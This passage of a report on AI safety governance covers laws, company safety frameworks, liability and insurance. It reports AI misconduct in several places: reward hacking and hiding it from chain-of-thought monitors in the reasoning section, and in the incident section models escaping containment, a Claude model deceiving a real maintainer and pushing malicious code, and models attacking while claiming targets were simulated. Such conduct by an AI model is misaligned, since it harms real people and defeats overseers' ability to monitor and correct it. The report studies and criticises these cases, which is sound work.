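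The EU has the strongest rule on outside checks. It expects developers to give evaluators adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, and recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. California relies more on insiders. It protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months.

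The Code and SB 53 went further than the companies had by requiring developers to assess loss of control, a risk that only two of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed, Naver's and xAI's, had listed by that name. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta's framework had provisions on loss of control, and that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws helped, although the companies may also have been responding to their models' growing capabilities.

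SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding. California can fine the developer up to $1 million each time it breaks one of its own rules. This resembles the school rule for doctors, except that the Iowa court also held every school to ordinary care and skill. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any material change.

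California's $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. It is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest that California counts as large. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of such models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer might worry more about the damage to its reputation from a public finding than about California's fine.

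By late 2026 there had been little time to see how strictly regulators would enforce these rules. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025, but Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The American laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws stand unless Congress or the courts override them.

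In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security. This was the most forceful intervention of the year, and it relied on export-control powers rather than any of these safety laws. A developer could not have predicted the order from its own framework or from SB 53.

### Whether developers keep their promises

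The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for reducing large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on their safety practices up to early June 2026. These were the grades:

| Company | Overall | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
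| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Each of the top four scored at least as well on its framework as it did overall, which fits the Institute's complaint that companies' actions on safety lag behind what they say. The gap was wide at xAI. METR had counted its framework among the nine with conditions for holding back a release, but the Index found that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, so the thresholds were in effect not binding. Mistral and Z.ai had both signed the Seoul commitments, yet the Index was still urging them to publish full frameworks.

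The grades are partly a matter of opinion. The experts chose their own weights for the evidence, and four of the nine companies did not answer the Institute's questionnaire. One of the 37 indicators was whether a company had endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised, and another was whether it took part in the Institute's survey. Still, these factors cannot explain the difference between a company that publishes detailed test results and one that publishes no framework.

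The Index's most important finding for a shared standard is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a red line. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its framework. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

A reasonable argument for that condition is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world may be no safer. But if every developer waits for the others, nobody stops. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of a joint pause, but neither has defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide, so a promise to stop under those conditions commits them to very little.

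Developers have sometimes held back a model on their own, without a joint pause. The Index describes Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, as one of several systems that companies judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Restricting who can use a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than halting work on the next one, and a company can do it without falling behind in research.

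### Leaving the written reasoning alone

Developers read a model's written reasoning, called the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. Under a proposed rule, nobody should penalise a model in training for what it writes there. This practice has few of the drawbacks of a pause.

The reason is easiest to see in "reward hacking", where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test of its own computer code. Suppose that honest work earns one point 40 per cent of the time and a shortcut earns it 90 per cent of the time. If a developer deducts 0.6 points whenever the model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, the averages become:

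- 0.4 points for honest work
- 0.3 points for a shortcut that the model mentions
- 0.9 points for a shortcut that it does not mention

With the penalty, a model scores higher by working honestly than by cheating openly, but it scores highest by cheating silently. Training favours whatever scores highest, so the developer may end up with a model that cheats just as much but no longer writes about it. Without the penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of what it writes.

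In a small Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but solutions with the characteristics of hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

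If the 26 per cent is a fair measure of how much hacking increased, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks left out of the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those included in it fell from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement even though hacking had increased, and someone who only searched for suspicious words would have seen a dramatic improvement.

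In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both runs were small, and the one with the penalty did not produce a production model. The size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model, though the incentive would be the same.

Other developers have reasons to follow the rule. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz bluntly states it as a ban on training against whatever tool the developer uses to catch misbehaviour, and describes an OpenAI paper that found models learned to hide their intentions after enough of this training. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) more mildly asked developers to consider how their decisions affect whether people can monitor the reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist,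 Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that paper, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

That falls short of a settled custom. Google has an explicit policy, OpenAI has published evidence in favour of one, and outsiders can't see what happens in any developer's training runs. A judge could ask a tug captain whether he had a radio, but checking whether a developer had kept its reasoning-based penalties at zero would require inspecting its training code. Google's accident also shows that a policy is not enough by itself, because an engineer can break this rule without knowing it. A usable standard would probably have to require checks on what information reaches the reward system.

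The rule also needs careful wording. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, without using a monitor or labelling anything as bad. In three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, this training made monitoring easier. A flat ban on training applied to the reasoning would prohibit this method along with Google's mistake. Isambard Kingdom Brunel had the same worry about a rule against cast iron.

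A more serious difficulty is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even if no developer interferes with it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported the reassuring finding that models had little control over what they wrote. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that some ordinary training methods increase that control, and that better base models can do more without writing anything down. It predicts that monitoring will become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

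Developers can still choose how quickly this happens. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that they should not make models more capable in ways that leave people less able to scrutinise them. Following that advice might require a developer to give up a better design, a much larger sacrifice than keeping a penalty away from the reasoning, so researchers who agree about the penalty could easily disagree about the design. For now, Constantin reports, the EU's Code makes the 2025 paper's request a filing requirement, and developers must tell the AI Office how well people can monitor their models.

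### Reviewing incidents

Boiler inspectors and anesthesiologists learned much from records of past failures. AI developers began to build such records in 2026, after several models under test took actions against real people or companies. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, that Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by mistake, and that the UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the cases had one failure in common: "You just don't test without monitoring."

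In the Institute's case, a Claude model deceived the maintainer of a real software project. The Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. The Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed the incident and explained that it tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. In October the Institute published a second review, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which examined why the model behaved this way. Anthropic published its own analysis of the test that month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

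Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulations for the Institute and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a tester could dismiss almost any failure by saying the model did not think the situation was real.

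According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agreed about what the model had done. Both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware that they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a good test result means much less.

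Testers changed their methods despite that dispute. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the Institute tested another company's model before its release, simulating the whole scenario so that no action could reach the real world. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Full simulation protects bystanders whatever the reason for a model's behaviour, but it may also make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

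Outside review of developers' incidents is also becoming more common. After its earlier accidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic gave METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. This is much closer to an inspection than anything the Mississippi River Commission accepted, but Anthropic chose the investigator and agreed on the terms with it.

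The new laws might not have required any of these reviews. The incidents on Kodama and Chen's lists mostly involve deaths, injuries, stolen models or serious damage. SB 53 also covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Institute says its incident caused no real-world harm, so the incident probably falls outside most of these categories. Jeffrey Cooper's interviews with anesthesiologists were useful because they recorded near misses, and a law that requires reports only after serious harm will miss most evidence of that kind.

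### A common standard or self-written rules

The frameworks look most like the start of a shared standard when compared with earlier cases. Boiler makers took about 25 years to go from a common written standard to a national code. AI developers went from the first framework, in September 2023, to a binding California law in under two and a half years. The rules follow the companies' own practices closely enough that lawmakers did not have to invent a system of thresholds, tests and safeguards. Developers who expect very different dangers can use the same system, and surveys of experts show broad support for most of its parts.

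These practices are arguably not a standard, because the developers wrote the rules, carry out most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. The Index found that even updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers described the retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost". A developer that expects to cross one of its thresholds can revise the framework first, whereas a doctor who fell below the standard of his school could not change its textbooks before the trial. In California, the developer will then have to comply only with the revised framework.

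Testing before release, publishing the results and reporting incidents have become firmer practices since the Seoul summit, and the laws now require some version of each. Promises to stop development have weakened over the same period, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code sets a fixed level of ability at which every developer must stop. The difference is mainly due to competition. A developer can run another test without falling far behind its rivals, but it would halt a promising model only if it thought the danger was large, or if someone could make its rivals halt too.

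## How courts and insurers may set a standard for AI developers

California's SB 53 lets an AI developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but a jury hearing a negligence suit against the developer has to make its own judgment. American courts have judged software engineering, a closely related trade, for decades, and no professional standard of care has become established there.

### Software engineers and the Texas licence

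In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering it could license. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), by the board's former executive director, describes the licensing requirements. No national examination in the subject existed, so an applicant needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree), and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers.

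Most people who wrote software that could endanger others did not need the licence. Like nearly every state, Texas exempted engineers who worked only on their full-time employer's own products, as long as they did not call themselves engineers outside the company. An employee could therefore write the software for his company's pacemakers without a licence, although a consultant needed one to write control software for a power station.

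The board asked two societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help with an examination. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing. According to the ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, the public would take a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, but "our state of knowledge and practice is too immature to give such assurances."

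*Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, made the same point more bluntly: "We do not have building codes for programs." Some members of the ACM's advisory panel had wanted to help anyway because they thought licensing was inevitable. Others hoped the process would help the field mature. Boiler makers had started with an imperfect code and revised it, but they could test a boiler by filling it with cold water and checking for leaks. Nobody had a comparable test for a program or its programmer.

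A second ACM task force studied software that people's lives depend on. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, its chairs explained why they opposed licensing. Engineers had no agreed body of knowledge about such software and had done little scientific evaluation of their own techniques. Examiners had also switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates challenged their marks in court, and the task force doubted that such questions could test the relevant skill.

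The examination did not begin until 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, according to NCEES, the council of licensing boards that ran it, and the council dropped it after April 2019. NSPE, an engineers' society that had helped to develop it, acknowledged in *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that the examination had "struggled to reach an audience". Four years after the Texas decision, two professors at Rice University in Houston had already reported in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that licensing had had practically no effect. Not one student had asked them about it, although the university had renamed its software engineering course "software construction" as a precaution.

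Disagreement about the state of knowledge cannot fully explain this failure. Nineteenth-century doctors disagreed at least as much and still got licensing laws, by examining every candidate in the subjects the schools shared. Engineering candidates also had subjects in common, but these included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which most programmers never use. The exemption probably mattered more, because it let most programmers work without a licence at no disadvantage, while doctors eventually could not practise without one.

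Courts have cited the lack of a licence as one reason not to treat programmers as professionals. In Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital (1992), the judge found that software developers lacked the marks of a profession, which include long formal training, a licence, a demanding code of ethics and a system of discipline. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that every court to consider the question has refused to treat them as professionals. A programmer can still be liable for ordinary negligence, but cannot rely on customary practice as a defence in the way a doctor traditionally could.

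### When custom should decide

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, thinks the judges looked at the wrong things. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, points out that medicine had little prestige and was full of infighting when courts began to defer to its customs, so doctors did not earn that deference with good schools or strict ethics. On Choi's account, courts should let custom set the standard when three conditions hold:

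- The work requires judgment because the science behind it is uncertain.
- Some bad outcomes are inevitable, even when the practitioner is competent.
- Society needs the service anyway.

Doctors meet all three conditions. Electricians do not meet the first, because they largely agree on how to wire a house safely. Keeping tigers is risky and unpredictable, but it does not meet the third, because society can manage without it.

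The choice of standard could decide a case. Suppose a developer filters dangerous requests but does not monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and a criminal uses its model to empty someone's bank account. Under a reasonable care standard, a jury may find the developer negligent even if no other developer monitors accounts, as Learned Hand's opinion in the tugboat case allows. Under a customary care standard, the developer wins by showing that its peers don't monitor accounts either, or perhaps that a respectable minority of them don't.

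Choi believes that ordinary software developers meet all three conditions, but is less sure about AI developers. Much of AI developers' work is routine. They reuse standard software, choose a limited number of settings and rely on training data for the rest, and they can measure a model's errors more easily than those of a conventional program. Experts might therefore be able to agree on how to do the work properly, in which case the ordinary standard of reasonable care would be enough. But for now, Choi thinks AI developers' choices are "guided more by folk wisdom than by scientific understanding", which favours a standard based on custom.

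The third condition counted against them because Choi did not think in early 2024 that AI had become essential. Choi compared AI to aviation in the 1930s, which American lawyers classed as so dangerous that operators had to pay for crash damage however careful they had been. Choi recommended the same rule, called strict liability, for AI until society came to depend on it. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, agreed that strict liability was the best rule in the near term.

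That September, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi was more sympathetic to customary care, calling it arguably the better fit for such a fast-changing field. Under that standard, experts would have to testify in public about their customs, and courts could still punish practices that nobody defends. Strict liability, by contrast, encourages safety only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. If they don't, it only penalizes building AI. The two articles are more consistent than they look, since people who want less AI built may welcome that penalty.

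Choi also warned that developers might "devolve into guilded sects" instead of finding common methods. Most developers test their models in broadly similar ways, but they might split over what makes a model safe enough to release. One might trust a model because its written reasoning looks honest, while another might accept only evidence from its internal activity. If courts judged each developer by the standards of its own school, as the Iowa court judged botanic doctors, they could protect a method that doesn't work. They would also have trouble defining a school, because so few companies train frontier models that one company might be a whole school.

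Sharma (2025) wants AI engineering to become a true profession and argues that a new standard of care is unlikely to reform it without self-governing institutions and a change of culture. The Texas licence partly supports that view, because the state created a legal category for software engineers before they wanted to join it.

### Standards as evidence

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards only as evidence, for example as a basis for an expert's opinion or as proof that a precaution was possible. In their survey of technology cases, they found no strong equivalent of the deference that doctors received, and they think judges will be especially reluctant to defer to AI engineers, whose profession is not licensed. Another reason is that industries have usually written standards after enough accidents to show which precautions work, but AI companies and governments began writing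 them much earlier.

Much of the argument will be about whether a standard applies to the case. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, someone is injured in May, and the industry publishes a standard in June that requires a test the developer never ran. The victim's lawyer can use the standard to show that the test was feasible. The developer can reply that nobody expected developers to run it in March. If another company built the product that caused the injury, each company may also argue that the standard was written for the other.

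Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) put more weight on such standards in *Catastrophic Liability*, arguing that voluntary ones, such as the risk framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force through negligence law. The two positions differ little in practice. A voluntary standard used as evidence can lose a developer its case, so the developer's lawyers have to take it seriously, but they cannot promise that following it will win.

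The same reasoning applies to a developer's own safety framework. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts accept a company's internal policies as evidence, and that a company's departure from its own safety practice can count against it if the departure increased the risk. If a developer promised to test a model every three months but stopped after one test, a plaintiff could easily argue to a jury that the developer was careless.

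That does not make the promise a legal duty. To sue over a voluntary undertaking, a victim usually has to show that someone relied on it or that it made the danger worse. Hardly anyone injured in a cyberattack will have read the framework of the company whose model the attacker used. Negligence law therefore holds a developer to its framework only weakly, and mostly when the framework is specific, because a vague one gives a plaintiff less to quote. California can partly fill this gap by fining developers that break their own rules, since the state does not have to find an injured person who relied on those rules.

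### What the lawsuits have settled

The lawsuits that have tested these ideas concern chatbots and their users, not the biological weapons and escaped models that frontier frameworks describe. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother alleged that her son had become dependent on a role-playing chatbot and that this led to his suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed. According to Fathom, an organisation that wants experts to keep standards of care for AI up to date, the negligence claim survived because the mother alleged that the developers knew the product's risks and so created a foreseeable danger by releasing it.

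The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat all of the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the parties reportedly settled on undisclosed terms. The ruling suggests that a chatbot company can owe its users a duty of care, but no jury decided how much care the company owed. Hurwitz and Lu note that early settlements like this one slow the growth of case law, although companies may still change their products to avoid further lawsuits.

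OpenAI faces many similar claims. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven lawsuits that two legal groups filed for teenagers and adults. They alleged that the company released its GPT-4o model too early, "despite internal warnings" that it was dangerously sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear). If the plaintiffs can prove that, they hardly need an industry standard, because they can argue that a reasonable company would have listened to its own staff, just as the man with the haystack should have listened to his neighbours.

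State governments have mostly chosen a different law. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that many states would bring such cases in 2026, and reported that Kentucky had hired a firm that helped lead the opioid and social media litigation. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and the elderly, and how sycophantic ChatGPT is. OpenAI told reporters that it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

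Florida sued OpenAI that same month. On 14 October eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust, because the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the complaints also cover more than conversations with vulnerable users. The states had reason to be optimistic, since Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

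Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, reports that the eight suits rely on consumer protection laws. Under such laws, a state generally has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, not that it fell below a standard of care. The cases could therefore end without any ruling on how carefully a developer must test a chatbot. They may still affect safety by holding companies to what they tell the public. Technical standards can help establish what a company has claimed. In a suit over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature, for example, the industry's definitions of automation levels help show what Tesla promised by using that name.

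In response to the states, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. This is partly an argument from industry custom, which would help the company in a negligence case but would not decide the case.

The harms that worry safety researchers most would be harder to sue over. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, or whose system it was. If she does, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. That argument would be weaker if the developer's own framework lists such crimes among the risks. But some courts have protected gun makers from claims even when the misuse was foreseeable, and states could differ about AI as they have about guns.

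### Does liability discourage testing?

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that they give every developer a reason not to collect warnings about its own models. Internal warnings like those alleged at OpenAI are useful to a plaintiff, so a developer that finds a danger may be creating evidence against itself. Yet the public depends on developers to discover what their models can do.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would do $100 million of damage. A test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw if it is there, and repairing it costs $30 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, would cost $4 million on average and prevent an average of $10 million in damage, so a careful developer would test.

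Now suppose the developer skips the test. If victims win only one case in five because they can rarely prove that the developer should have known about the flaw, it can expect to pay $2 million, which makes skipping the test the cheaper choice. If courts instead treat skipping the test as careless in itself, and victims win four cases in five, the developer can expect to pay $8 million and would save money by testing.

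So a shared standard that requires testing can reverse the incentive, because the broader the agreement on a test, the harder it is to excuse leaving it out. The example also shows that this works only for tests that other developers run or that a court would find obviously necessary. A developer that thinks of a new test for a risk nobody has studied still has a reason not to run it, and in a field that changes this fast, those tests may be the most important.

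Kierans and colleagues argue that companies benefit from openness. They cite research on nuclear plant security, done with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Similarly, the lawsuits that anesthesiologists feared from written monitoring standards did not materialise. But nuclear operators and anesthesiologists knew fairly well what good practice looked like. Blood pressure records show that a doctor was paying attention, but if a developer documents a model's worrying behaviour, theMAIN thing those records show may be that the developer released it anyway.

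Rules of evidence give developers a little protection. Courts often limit how plaintiffs can use a company's repairs after an accident as evidence against it, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Hurwitz and Lu expect constant disputes over this rule, because developers update their models all the time and each update might show that they could have made one sooner.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger exchange, in which private bodies licensed by the government would check that a developer met a demanding standard of care. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort when a customer misused its model. Developers would have much less to fear from written warnings, and experts could keep revising the standard instead of waiting for a jury to judge decade-old decisions.

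Ball's proposal would also stop people from suing when a lax inspector had failed to protect them. Developers could choose among competing bodies, so Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom would have to be strong. In Kansas in 1879, a doctor whom one medical board had found incompetent could apply to another.

The other remedy is to require tests for dangers. If the law requires developers to run these tests, or an outside body with access to the models runs them, a developer can no longer protect itself by not knowing. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice partly do this by requiring developers to assess certain risks, though mostly risks already identified.

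### What insurers will cover

The ACM's task force predicted that if juries found a practice negligent, insurers would advise their clients to stop it and charge less to those who did. It feared that courts and insurers would eventually have more say than engineers in what counted as good engineering. The Harvard anesthesiologists' insurer had already shown that an insurer could influence professional standards for the better, but it had a file of past accidents to study.

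Many insurers have begun by trying to avoid AI losses. Verisk, which writes policy wordings that much of the American insurance industry uses, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley sought regulators' permission to offer their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. These exclusions apply to ordinary businesses that use AI as well as to the companies that build it. An exclusion leaves the customer to bear the loss without specifying what precautions to take. This may make the customer more cautious, or it may just leave the people harmed without compensation.

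A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI and inspect the system first. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to back policies from Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses a customer's model and pays out if the model later performs much worse than expected. The same year an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, published a standard for AI agents and planned to insure companies that passed an audit against it. The Hartford company took a similar approach to boilers, but boilers exploded often, so its inspectors could compare the defects they found with actual explosions. AI auditors do not yet know which faults tend to come before a disaster.

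The lack of a record makes catastrophes almost impossible to price. Suppose five developers have each operated for three years without a $1 billion accident. By the usual statistical test, those 15 accident-free years are consistent with a yearly risk per developer of anywhere from close to zero to 18 per cent. A fair yearly premium for one developer could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $180 million, before the insurer adds its costs.

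AI losses may also occur all at once. If 10,000 drivers each have a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a given year, their insurer can expect about 100 claims, and nearly always between 70 and 130. If 10,000 businesses rely on the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance in a given year that a flaw in it harms them all, the average is still 100 claims a year. But the insurer will usually get none, and about one year in a hundred it will get 10,000. It could collect premiums for decades without learning whether it had charged enough.

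Insurers can learn more quickly about the harms in the chatbot suits because those harms are much more common. Dozens of private plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, and insurers can learn something from each settlement about what such a claim costs. They could also see whether companies that check users' ages or pass conversations about self-harm to a person have fewer claims, and might soon be able to offer those companies lower premiums if they do.

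For the largest disasters, neither lawsuits nor insurance gives a developer enough reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion to lower the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, so omitting it would be negligent by Learned Hand's inequality. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by at most $1 billion, and its shareholders would be better off without it. An insurer's liability is likewise capped at the policy limit.

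The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it could obtain. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI developers whose safety practices a federal body has certified. They acknowledge that the nuclear cap gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage from a meltdown.
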